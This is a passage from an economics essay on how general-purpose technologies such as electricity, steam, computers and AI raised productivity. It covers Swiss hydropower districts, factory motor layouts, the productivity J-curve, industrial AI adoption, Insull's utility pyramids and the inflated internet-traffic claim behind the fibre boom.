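| Points added to yearly labour productivity growth by computer-using services, 1990–95 | just over 0.2 | just over 0.6 |
| The same, 1996–2000 | above 1.2 | under 0.2 |
| Separate computer science department at Stanford and at the University of Tokyo | 1965 | 1991 |
| New computing specialists per year, 1995 (Japan = 100) | 168 | 100 |
| New computing specialists per year, 2001 (Japan = 100) | nearly 300 | 100 |
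| Software engineers with a graduate degree, 2007 | about 20% | 10% |

American universities had moved early. Between 1979 and 1989, the number of undergraduate computer science degrees they awarded each year more than tripled, as did the number of computer science teachers with doctorates. Japan's education ministry controlled the country's universities closely, which made it hard for them to found new departments quickly or arrange partnerships with companies. Japan's computing society revised its model curriculum in 1997 and 2007, each time following an American version that was six years old. The United States also recruited programmers from abroad, and the table's figures for new specialists include them.

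Those figures are less favourable to Ding when measured per head. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so in 1995 it was adding slightly more computing specialists per head. By 2001 the United States was adding up to 50% more per head than Japan. American productivity growth took off after 1995, so this gap opened during the boom rather than before it, and the boom may have drawn students and immigrants into computing. Ding has two partial answers. The estimate for Japan is probably too high, because it counts half of all newly admitted foreign engineers, researchers and transferred staff as computing workers, and the American graduates of the 1980s were already working when the boom began.

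Defenders of the older theory reply that by the 1990s the leading industry had become software and chip design, which Microsoft and Intel dominated. Ding objects that a country can have the largest producers without making the best use of their products, and that both companies often kept their technical plans from firms that might have built on them. The service-industry figures support him. But the United States led in both software and the use of computers, so the Japanese case is better evidence against relying on electronics manufacturing than against trying to lead in invention generally.

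### The objections to Ding

In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), four sets of reviewers questioned Ding's theory and he replied. David Kang argued that Japan was never likely to catch up, because it had far fewer people and its leaders avoided economic reform. Ding answered that in the early 1990s Japan's income per head reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. These figures cannot come from the same measure, since a country with half the people and 85 percent of the income per head would have an economy about 43 percent as large. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the strong yen. Still, population does not explain why Japanese services gained so little from computers. A failure to reform might explain it, and Ding's evidence does not rule that out.

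Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised a more serious problem with using the theory before a technology has spread. Ding does not specify which arrangements make skill infrastructure effective, so there is a danger of calling a country's schools good because its technology spread. Ding conceded the lack of specifics, but wrote that the function of broadening engineering knowledge stays the same. He also suggested that decentralised systems may adapt faster to new demands.

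Drezner objected that the theory helps only in hindsight, because governments cannot tell beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding pointed to research on early signs in patents, such as how many technical fields mention a new technology. The problem matters because the useful skills in Ding's cases were specific. Many Americans in the late 1980s believed that Japan owed its manufacturing success to having more engineers. The counts behind that belief left out American programmers and systems analysts, the people who mattered for computing, whose numbers had roughly doubled between 1970 and 1982. A country that had simply trained more engineers of every existing kind might have missed these specialists.

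Ding told a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was asking only how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. He does not claim to explain everything about national power. In 2022, he estimated that AI might take four decades to affect national productivity. Wei and Solingen wonder whether AI might be an exception that drives its own spread by replacing workers. If AI could adapt itself to each trade, the supply of human engineers would matter less than in any of Ding's cases.

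### Switzerland's twenty-year head start

Districts within one country are easier to compare than whole countries, which differ in too many ways for a comparison of three or four to show what engineering education is worth. Switzerland offers an unusually clean test. *The Long-run Gains from the Early Adoption of Electricity* (Brey, 2021) follows all 178 Swiss districts from 1860 to the present.

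Imported coal was expensive in Switzerland, so falling water was the only economical source of electricity. Until about 1900 nobody could send electricity far, so factories that used it had to be near the river that generated it. That constraint disappeared as the longest Swiss transmission line grew from 35 km in 1901 to 72 km in 1904 and 135 km in 1908. Districts whose rivers happened to bend and drop in the right places therefore got electricity up to 20 years before the rest.

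Businesses still chose where to build power stations, and they may have preferred places that were growing anyway. To address this, Brey used a government survey in which engineers had mapped more than 1,000 possible sites, ignoring existing buildings and local demand. He used the power available at those sites as an instrumental variable, meaning that he predicted from it how much electricity each district would generate by 1900 and then compared districts by these predictions. The predictions reflect geography rather than where businesses chose to build.

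The method works only if the rivers made no difference before electricity, and Brey checked this in several ways. In 1880, manufacturing employed 38 percent of workers in districts with some hydropower potential and 34 percent in districts with none, a gap that could be due to chance. The two groups also changed in similar ways between 1860 and 1880. Old watermills did not cluster at good hydropower sites, since wooden wheels and belts could not handle so much energy. However, potential power per resident, the measure he used, was higher in farming districts until he adjusted for altitude and location.

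Between 1880 and 1900, the share of workers in farming fell by an additional 3.1 percentage points for every extra 50 watts of electric power per resident, roughly the draw of one old-fashioned light bulb. The plausible range is about 1 to 5.5 points. Most of these workers went into manufacturing. Few newcomers moved in, so local people must have learned the new jobs.

The early districts soon lost their head start in electricity. The share of Swiss firms with access to electricity rose from 5 percent in 1895 to 43 percent in 1911 and 94 percent in 1937. Brey found no significant difference in electricity use per factory worker between early and late districts by 1929. But the economic gap did not close. The same 50 watts was associated with a manufacturing share 3.9 percentage points higher in 1941 and 3.3 points higher in 2011, and with average incomes 2,127 francs, or 4 percent, higher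 in 2010.

Part of this difference may be a transfer from other districts, as in the valley power line example. Switzerland was also well prepared in other ways. Gugerli (2008), in *Sociocultural Aspects of Technological Change*, notes that historians usually credit its early electrification to skilled workers and engineers and strong financial markets, as well as to water. A country with suitable rivers but without these other advantages might have gained much less.

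### Did schooling carry the effect?

Brey's explanation is that early electricity led people to get more education, and that education kept these districts inventive after everyone had electricity. The best evidence comes from the army, which tested every Swiss recruit at about age 19. The results are grouped by where the recruit had gone to primary school, so people who moved later do not distort them. To get the top mark in arithmetic, a recruit had to solve problems such as this: a man borrows 2,160 francs at 4½ percent and repays 2,207.25, so how many days did he have the loan? (The answer is 175, counting 360 days to the year.)

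For each extra 50 watts per resident, the share of recruits with top marks rose by 2.7 percentage points between 1880 and 1900, and by 4.7 points between 1880 and 1910. The larger effect in 1910 makes sense, because that year's recruits were only nine in 1900. The gain was in roughly secondary-level knowledge, which was still uncommon, and the share who reached a basic standard hardly changed.

New schools opened too, although the evidence is patchier. In the 63 more populous districts, average exposure to early electricity was associated with about 115 more students in vocational and technical education by 1910. Across all 178 districts, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because pupils from thinly populated areas boarded elsewhere. Voters in the early districts later supported national spending on education and research more strongly, by up to 9 percentage points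 in a 1973 referendum, but the estimate for the first such vote, in 1902, is imprecise. Since 1980, inventors in districts with an extra 50 watts per resident have registered 28 percent more patents per person, mostly in small towns and villages.

The village of Gampel had 421 residents in 1880. In 1897 the chemical company Lonza set up there to make calcium carbide, using power from its own hydroelectric station. The village council later founded the area's first secondary school, with an entrance exam. Neighbouring councils declined to help, even though the state covered 30 percent of the cost. Lonza closed the Gampel plant in 1964, but in 2008 the village still had an unusually industrial and skilled workforce.

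Brey also tested other explanations for the lasting gap. Power generation provided too few jobs to account for it, and the early districts did not attract enough people for city growth to explain it. According to *Sparking Knowledge* (2025), a notice from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) about the published version, he also found no evidence that household electrification or windfalls from the water itself explained the gap.

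Schooling therefore remains a likely cause, but nobody can say how large its effect was. Rivers determined more or less at random which districts got electricity early, but schools were not spread randomly. Electricity raised local incomes, and richer towns can afford more education, so some of the schooling may have resulted from prosperity. The early districts also ended up with denser railways, which are another possible cause. Chemical companies account for most of the extra manufacturing jobs in 1975, which suggests that part of the effect comes from large firms staying near where they began. Brey replies that textile mills, an older industry already past its peak, also survived better in the early districts, which clustering by new firms would not explain.

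### Steam power in France

An early start does not always help in the long run. In *Flowers of Evil?*, Franck and Galor (2018) studied how the French departments with the most steam power in the 1860s fared later. Their main source of natural variation in steam power was distance from Fresnes-sur-Escaut, a northern town where a steam engine first ran commercially in 1732. Engines spread outwards from there, so departments farther away had fewer of them for reasons unrelated to how rich they already were.

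| Year | Difference in income per head for a department with 10% more steam power in 1860–65 |
|---|---|
| 1860 | +1.0% |
| 1901 | +2.3% |
| 1930 | +1.0% |
| 2001–05 | −0.6% |

Someone assessing steam in 1901, or even in 1930, would have judged it a success for the places that adopted it. Franck and Galor attribute the later reversal to steam favouring industries that needed many unskilled workers, which led families in those places to expect less from education. To separate the effect of family attitudes from that of local schools and jobs, they studied more than 2,100 people whose parents had moved from another department. Those whose parents came from old industrial areas were more likely to have taken vocational qualifications than others born in the same department, even when their parents had similar occupations.

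The long-run estimate assumes that distance from one northern town affected modern incomes only through steam. That is a strong assumption over 140 years, in a region that was a battlefield in the First World War. Franck and Galor controlled for German occupation, borders and distance from Paris, among other things, but they may have missed other influences. The estimated effect of modest differences in steam power is also small.

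Even so, the contrast with Switzerland fits the idea that early adoption has lasting benefits when it gives people a reason to study. Swiss chemical plants needed technicians, whereas French steam-powered mills needed manual workers. Vocational education was a step up for a Swiss teenager in 1910 but is the less ambitious choice in modern France, so the label on a course is a poor guide to its value. The studies also differ in timing, since Brey measured electricity within 20 years of its first use, while steam had been in France for more than a century by the 1860s. Because the comparison covers only two countries, the skill the work required is a reasonable but unproven explanation for the difference.

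### The internet in American counties

*The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) compared wage growth in American counties between 1995 and 2000 with local firms' investment in advanced internet technology, meaning more than basic access. The data came from a company that tracked over 300,000 business establishments.

Firms across the country invested in the internet, but this investment was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6 percent of counties. These counties already had high incomes, well-educated residents, large populations and many firms that relied on information technology. Researchers found no relationship between advanced internet use and wages in the other counties. The internet accounted for more than half of the difference in wage growth between the two groups.

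Greenstein suspected that the prosperous cities had sophisticated companies that already knew how to use the technology, according to CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012). That would fit Ding's argument, since the gains would have gone to places that already had the skills. But the four advantages occurred together, so the study cannot show that education made the difference. Its data also end in 2000, at the peak of the technology boom, so it cannot show whether the wage gains lasted.

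The Swiss districts that gained from electricity had no such advantages in 1880. They were no more industrial than the others, and many were remote. But they had a resource that nobody could yet move, so companies like Lonza had to come to them and train whoever lived there. By contrast, a firm in Manhattan or San Francisco could use the internet where it was, and had no need to move to a poor county that got connected in 1998.

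## Redesigning work around the technology

When Lonza came to Gampel, it could plan its works around electricity from the start. Most manufacturers of the 1890s already owned a factory that ran on steam or water. They could swap the engine for a motor and leave the rest alone, or put a motor on every machine and rearrange the building. The second option eventually brought larger gains, but it cost more and meant scrapping equipment that still worked.

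### From central shafts to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. The whole system ran from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory. Devine describes how electric motors took over this work in stages.

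| Layout | What each motor drove | When it was common | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric line shaft drive | The old shafts, and through them hundreds of machines | 1880s and 1890s | Power could come from a distant river or coal depot |
| Group drive | A short shaft serving one group of machines | 1890s to the First World War | Each department could run separately and face any direction |
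| Unit drive | A single machine | Late 1910s onwards | Machines could stand in the order of the work |

The first layout left the factory floor as it was. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one basement motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Some older plants kept this arrangement for decades, and a shoe factory in Maine used it until 1962.

Group drive gave managers more freedom to shut down idle machinery and choose a factory's layout. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting, and managers could stop the motor in any department that had no work. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very hard to power with belts from a central shaft. Walls and floors no longer needed holes for belts, so fire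 spread less easily and many owners paid lower insurance premiums.

Saving energy was a weak reason to convert. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1 percent of that cost.

Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to be big enough for its own machine's heaviest load, whereas a group motor could be smaller than its machines' combined maximum because some were idle while others worked hard. But unit drive cleared the ceiling of shafts, so overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor and roofs could be lighter. Workers also had better light and less greasy dust. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor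 who had studied electric factories, reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who were pleased enough with their motors to talk about them at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

An owner who wanted unit drive in 1901 also had trouble buying suitable machines, because toolmakers still designed most of them for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their range to unit drive. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric, which sold motors, thought it hard to say which layout was better without knowing all the conditions in a factory. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

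### Why many owners waited

Whether electricity was worth buying depended partly on whether a factory owner had already paid for a steam engine. Suppose a steam system costs $20,000 a year to run, plus $10,000 a year in loan repayments if the owner has to build it. An electric system costs $12,000 a year to run, plus $14,000 in repayments. Someone building a new factory chooses electricity, because it costs $26,000 a year in total and steam costs $30,000. Someone whose steam engine is already paid off keeps it, because it costs only $20,000 a year, unless electricity would raise the factory's earnings by more than $6,000 a year. Both owners are right, but the second owner's choice changes when the engine wears out and has to be replaced.

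American manufacturers behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) follows 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, using the state's annual labour reports. Steam-powered mills switched to electricity sooner than water-powered mills, which cost very little to run once the wheel was in place. After 1915, nearly all new mills opened with electricity. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 opened without it, and three of those had bought an old factory.

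Regions that industrialised late had an advantage for the same reason. In 1929 cotton mills in North Carolina bought 77 percent of their power as electricity, while those in Massachusetts, the older textile state, bought 41 percent.

Some owners did not choose to wait. Five of the 19 late mills without electricity stood in towns where no other mill had it either. Lack of money may have been another obstacle. Among factories in other industries in 1915, those owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. The gap fell to 9 points within the same industry and to 3 points among factories with similar capital, so Damron suspects that smaller owners could not raise the money. Some power companies tried to remove both obstacles. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to plan and install them for free.

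### Whether electrification was really slow to pay

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* made the best-known case that a new technology can take decades to raise productivity. David attributed the delay between the first electric motors and the productivity surge of the 1920s to the long life of existing plants and the time architects, engineers and managers needed to learn to use the new freedom in laying out factories. Growth-accounting studies, including David's, credit electrification with a quarter to a half of the decade's rise in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined).

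In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) later widened this into a general account of what he called a regime transition. A general-purpose technology needs new buildings, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, and these usually take decades to put in place. In the meantime, old equipment loses value and firms spend money on methods they later abandon. David stressed that no market mechanism guarantees that the transition will turn out well.

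*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) reaches a different conclusion. It uses census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Some areas lay within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant, about as far as cheap power reached, and some industries, such as flour milling, had needed far more power than others before electricity arrived. If electricity raised productivity, these power-intensive industries should have pulled further ahead of the rest near hydroelectric plants than elsewhere.

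Electricity soon raised productivity in industries that needed a lot of power. By 1900, a nearby power plant had raised output per worker in an industry with high power needs (at the 75th percentile) by 4 percent relative to one with low needs (at the 25th). The gain was about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. These industries also reorganised within ten years of getting electricity. They used more capital per worker, employed fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers, and divided the work among more occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity, rather than the difficulty of redesigning a factory.

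The 1900 result deserves some caution because it relies on a 1912 map of hydroelectric plants, some of which may not have existed in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues used a list of plants from 1900 instead, the results were much noisier and clear gains appeared only by 1920. Motors also drove so little factory machinery in 1899 that a 4 percent gain seems large, even near a waterfall. The effect for 1920 is also large, implying that 1 percent more electric power per unit of output raised output per worker by 1.5 percent. Cheap power may have brought other advantages, although the industries in question had no head start in 1880.

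Damron compared each cotton mill's productivity before and after it adopted electricity with that of mills that had not switched. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent. Better mills did not adopt electricity earlier, so good management is less likely to explain the gain. Damron's data include no output figures from before 1912, so they cannot show what happened in the 1890s, and they do not include the cost of conversion.

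Redesign also seems to have mattered in the North Carolina mills. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, but those that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, a gain that could be due to chance. Electrified mills had more spindles and horsepower per worker, but this explained little of the 11 percent gain. Damron infers that rearranging the machines explains much of the rest, though the reports do not describe how mills arranged their floors.

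Much of the dispute comes from differences in which places are counted. When Fiszbein and colleagues compare industries across the whole country, as most earlier researchers did, they find no gain until 1930. A technology can bring quick gains where access to it is cheap and still take forty years to show up in national figures, because most places lack that access. Researchers still disagree about whether expensive power or old factories held the other places back. National figures can't separate the two because both obstacles weakened at about the same time. Power companies supplied 36 percent of the motor capacity in factories in 1909 and 57 percent by 1919, just as unit drive was spreading. Based on the mills, I think cheap power made conversion worthwhile, and thorough conversion earned most of the money.

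The gains were uneven across the industry. In North Carolina, electrification raised wages by 3 to 5 percent for the best-paid men and women in a mill but did not change them for the lowest-paid. Fiszbein and colleagues found that cheap electricity increased both output and employment where firms were small. Productivity also rose where firms were large, but employment there grew little, perhaps because firms with less competition kept the savings as profit.

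### What firms bought along with their computers

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 but barely grew between 1966 and 1989. David lists three explanations that economists offered: statisticians might be measuring output badly, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or firms might still be in the middle of a long and costly changeover. He favoured the third. Daniel Sichel's simpler explanation was that computers were still too small a part of the country's capital to matter much.

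If firms were in the middle of a changeover, they should have been spending heavily on things other than computers. In *Intangible Assets* (2002), Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang looked for signs of this by comparing the stock market value of large American firms with the assets on their books. A dollar of ordinary plant and equipment added roughly a dollar to a firm's market value, but a dollar of computers was associated with around ten dollars.

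Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang estimated that each dollar of computers was associated with about ten dollars of a firm's market value. If the computers alone were worth ten times their price, firms would buy more until the difference disappeared. They therefore concluded that each dollar of computers came with about nine dollars of intangible capital, such as trained staff, new procedures and custom software, which accountants mostly do not record as assets. Versions of the ten-dollar estimate range from about five dollars to more than ten, depending on which firms and years the sample covers and how far the method removes lasting differences between firms. At five dollars, the intangible investment would be four times the cost of the computers instead of nine.

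In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, a related paper from the same year, Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt examined what the hidden investment consisted of. They matched data on large American firms' computers to a survey of how the firms organised work. Firms with more computers tended to give teams more authority and employ more skilled people, and computers contributed more to output in firms that did both.

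The obvious objection is that well-run firms may buy more computers, delegate more and hire better people, and would be worth more on the stock market even if the computers did nothing for them. Comparing firms at one date cannot rule this out.

Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found a better test in Europe, where similar workplaces had American or European owners. Their 2012 paper *Americans Do IT Better* reports that American multinationals got more output from their computers than other multinationals there. Workplaces also got more output from their computers after an American multinational took them over, but not after a takeover by another foreign multinational. The buildings and local workforce stayed largely the same, so the new management is the most likely cause, although American buyers may have picked workplaces that were ready to improve.

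Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen traced most of the American advantage to stricter practices in hiring, promoting, rewarding and dismissing people. This supports part of the objection, since good management mattered. But it mattered partly because it made computers more useful, so a badly run firm could not expect the same return from the same machines.

### The productivity J-curve

Spending on redesign makes productivity look worse before it looks better. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*. When employees spend a month writing new procedures, statisticians count their wages as a cost but do not count the procedures as output. Later, the procedures help produce goods that statisticians do count, and the firm seems to have become more productive for no visible reason.

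A simplified version of the accounting shows both effects. Let *Y* be a firm's recorded output in a year and *N* the value of the intangible capital it builds for itself. Its full output is *Q* = *Y* + *N*. Full output depends on ordinary capital, labour, the stock of intangible capital *U*, and overall efficiency *A*. Since *Y* = *Q* − *N*, any change in recorded output is the change in full output minus the change in *N*. Subtracting the contributions of extra labour and ordinary capital, as statisticians do, and dividing by *Y* gives

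recorded productivity growth = (*Q*/*Y*) × growth of *A* + *r*Δ*U*/*Y* − Δ*N*/*Y*,

where Δ means the change from one year to the next, and *r* is what each unit of intangible capital adds to output in a year. Early on, *N* jumps while *U* is still small or not yet in use, so the last term pulls recorded productivity down. Later, *N* falls back and *U* starts to pay, and both push it up.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees each produce $100,000 of output a year. The firm buys $100,000 of hardware and spends nine times as much on redesign, in line with the ten-dollar estimate. Five people work on the redesign in the first year and four in the second. From the third year, the new system adds $300,000 a year to output.

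| Year | Value of redesign work | Recorded output | Full output | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | $10.0m | $10.0m | $100,000 |
| 1 | $0.5m | $9.5m | $10.0m | $95,000 |
| 2 | $0.4m | $9.6m | $10.0m | $96,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $10.3m | $10.3m | $103,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 5 percent in the first year and rises by 7.3 percent in the third, although the real improvement is 3 percent. The firm has spent a total of $1 million and gets it back during year 6, or a year later if it must earn 10 percent interest on the money. If the hidden investment were only four times the cost of the hardware, the project would cost half as much and the dip would be less than half as deep.

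Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official level if the intangible capital that accompanied computer hardware and software were counted. That estimate depends heavily on using stock market values to infer how much intangible capital firms had built.

A failed project would look exactly the same in the first two rows of the table, so the J-curve gives a manager a reason to be patient with early losses but no way to know which losses will turn into gains. The example also assumes that redesign takes up only the time of the people working on it. In practice, changing a production line can disrupt everybody else's work, and the output they would have produced is really lost.

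### Early AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in firms that adopted AI before chatbots. Working with the US Census Bureau, they used two surveys. One recorded AI use in 2017 at about 55,000 manufacturing firms, and they could compare these firms' results with their results in 2012, when hardly any firm used AI. The other covered about 28,500 factories in 2021. The AI included machine vision for checking products and software that predicts when equipment will fail. About 23 percent of American factories used some AI in 2021, mostly for a small part of their work.

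McElheran and colleagues combined survey answers about several uses of AI into an index. They report results for a difference of one standard deviation, a common way to express a typical gap between adopters and others. Between 2012 and 2017, productivity fell by about 2 percent at firms that scored one standard deviation higher. In 2021, factories that scored one standard deviation higher were 1.33 percent less productive than others, after allowing for size, equipment, management, other software and many other factors. Well-run factories would normally be more productive and quicker to adopt AI, so these estimates may understate the loss.

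The paper also contains a far larger estimate, a 44 percent loss, which is easy to misread. McElheran and colleagues obtained it with an instrumental variable, the method Brey used for Swiss electricity. Their instrument was a survey question about obstacles to adoption. Factories whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI, by 0.08 of a standard deviation, and had about 6 percent lower output per worker. The method attributes that entire 6 percent to AI, which implies a far larger loss for a full standard deviation of AI use. If anything else made those factories even 1 percent less productive, that would appear in the estimate as a 12 percent loss from AI.

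McElheran and colleagues did find that the productivity gap was small and statistically insignificant in two groups of factories where expertise made no difference to AI use, as expected if the method worked. They apply the 44 percent only to marginal adopters, about 3 percent of their sample, which tended to have digitized little of their information. Even for this group, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

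### Which firms lost and which recovered

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Each additional standard deviation of AI use went with extra growth of 0.8 percent in employment, 0.5 percent in revenue and 0.3 percent in revenue per worker. McElheran and colleagues read this as the rising part of a J-curve. But the productivity gain was much smaller than the earlier fall of about 2 percent. The figures also cover only firms that survived until 2021, so the average across all firms is probably worse.

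The averages also hide a large difference by age. The paper's estimates imply the following effects of a one-standard-deviation higher AI score.

| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012 to 2017 | Growth in revenue per worker, 2017 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.1% | about zero |

The break-even age in the first period was about 13 years. Young firms gained in both periods and never dipped on this measure, while the oldest firms lost the most and had not begun to recover by 2021. The average J-curve may therefore reflect the mix of firms as much as the path of any single firm. However, the age difference in the later period is only marginally significant, and four years may be too short for an old factory to recover, since electrification took longer than that in many places.

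Older firms had more established routines to disrupt. In factories at least 25 years old, AI adoption was associated with a decline in management routines, especially those that told ordinary workers about production targets and involved them in reviewing results. These routines had helped managers learn from people on the line. McElheran and colleagues calculate that their decline could explain about half of the productivity loss at older factories, although this calculation relies on the same survey question as the 44 percent figure. Stocks of half-finished goods also rose, which suggests production was flowing less smoothly.

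Firms that aimed to grow through new products or new markets also lost less than others, but competing on low prices did not reduce losses. Factories that made a few products in a continuous flow seemed to lose less than average, probably because steady production gives a prediction system more to learn from.

Factories that closely monitored production used more AI, but those that tied pay and promotion strictly to performance used less. The management style associated with AI use differed somewhat from the one that had helped American firms in Europe use computers. A company that copied the earlier style might have prepared for computers rather than AI.

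### Returns from generative AI

Generative AI is easier to start using than a machine-vision system, because an employee can open a chatbot without changing anything else. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer support staff solve about 15 percent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. Such a gain in one task may not raise a firm's profits, because the firm still has to find a use for the time saved and keep up the quality of the work. McElheran and colleagues mention Klarna, a Swedish payments company that replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people again because the results were poor.

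Surveys of whole firms have found much smaller effects. For *Firm Data on AI*, released in February 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

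The survey recorded executives' impressions rather than figures from company accounts, and few firms then had much experience with AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own. The answers fit a J-curve, but they would also fit a technology that helps with individual tasks and does little for most firms. Comparing firms that redesign their work with similar firms that only hand out the software, over time, would help show which explanation is right.

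## Private bets on new companies and on capacity built ahead of demand

A cotton mill could rearrange its machines around electric motors only if there was already a power station within reach. Investors usually have to pay for such capacity before they know how many customers it will attract, and backers of start-ups make a similar bet. Many of these bets ruined the investors, but other people continued to use the power stations and cables they had funded.

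### How investors can lose while users gain

Suppose investors spend $1 billion on a cable network, $800 million of it borrowed at 8 percent interest. Running the network costs $40 million a year. They expect customers to pay $150 million a year, but a rival builds a similar network, prices fall, and revenue comes to only $70 million. That leaves $30 million after running costs to cover $64 million in interest, so the company defaults.

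Nobody has a reason to switch the network off, because each year of operation brings in $30 million more than it costs. The $1 billion is a sunk cost, which no decision now can recover. If the network has 20 years of life left, those yearly surpluses are worth about $295 million today at a discount rate of 8 percent. A buyer who pays $250 million at the bankruptcy sale therefore has a sound business at the same prices that ruined the first owners.

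Whether the network was worth building depends on how much customers value the service above what they pay. For the total benefit to cover the original $1 billion, customers would have to gain about $72 million a year for 20 years, beyond what they could have gained from the rival network. If the equipment lasted only five years, they would have to gain about $220 million a year, so this kind of argument depends heavily on how long the asset lasts.

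### Samuel Insull and the utility holding companies

Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary, took over a small Chicago power company in 1892. Most of its costs were for machines that stood idle for much of the day. He offered low rates to streetcar lines and factories, which used power when homes did not. He also bought some of the largest steam turbines in the world. Bigger turbines made electricity cheaper, which brought in more customers, so building ahead of demand paid well for decades.

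Expansion on that scale needed a lot of capital, and in the 1920s utilities raised much of it through holding companies, whose main assets are shares in other companies. A holding company could give a small-town utility good engineers and cheaper loans. When holding companies owned other holding companies, a few people could also control an enormous business with very little of their own money.

In the invented pyramid below, each holding company buys half of the voting shares in the company beneath it (in practice, slightly more than half). Every company sells bonds that pay 5 percent. The operating company earns $7 million before interest in a good year and 40 percent less in a bad one.

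| Company | Bonds | Voting shares | Return on shares, good year | Return on shares, bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | $60m | $40m | 10% | 3% |
| Lower holding company | $10m | $10m | 15% | 1% |
| Top holding company | $2.5m | $2.5m | 25% | cannot pay its interest |

Whoever owns just over half of the top company's shares, worth $1.25 million, controls $100 million of power stations and wires. They also earn the highest return in a good year, but in a bad year the top company defaults while the operating company still pays all its interest and has money left over.

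By 1932 the eight largest holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity industry. Insull borrowed heavily from banks in 1930 to buy out a rival investor, Cyrus Eaton, and pledged shares in his own companies as security. Share prices kept falling until the pledged shares no longer covered the loans, and his main holding companies went into receivership in April 1932. Insull left for Europe, came back under arrest in 1934, and was acquitted on fraud charges. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities entered bankruptcy or receivership.

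Insull's operating company in Chicago, Commonwealth Edison, never went bankrupt. The average household price of electricity nationwide fell from about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1930 to under 4 cents in 1940, a much larger drop than the 16 percent fall in consumer prices overall. But many holding companies had charged their own utilities inflated fees for management and engineering, which raised customers' bills. The companies had also left most farms without power, and rural lines later needed public loans.

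The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 targeted the industry's financing rather than its power stations. It limited the number of layers in a holding-company pyramid and generally restricted each holding company to one connected system, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. More than 200 holding companies had registered by the late 1930s, and only 18 remained by 1958. Congress repealed the Act in 2005. American utilities kept growing after the pyramids were broken up, which suggests that the industry did not need them, at least once it had matured.

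### The false claim behind the fibre boom

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecommunications boom from 1997 and stresses that new technology and new regulation had made the market very hard to forecast. A 1996 law had opened American telephone markets to competition. More than a dozen companies then built long-distance optical fibre networks, and many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months.

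According to Dreazen's 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, the claim came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. The US Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission repeated it with WorldCom as their only source. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company had routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic.

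Anyone could have checked the claim with a little arithmetic, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* in about 2001. Traffic that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold each year, or almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Starting from the known traffic of 1994, that would have given each of 500 million users about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second. Traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but from 1997 it roughly doubled each year.

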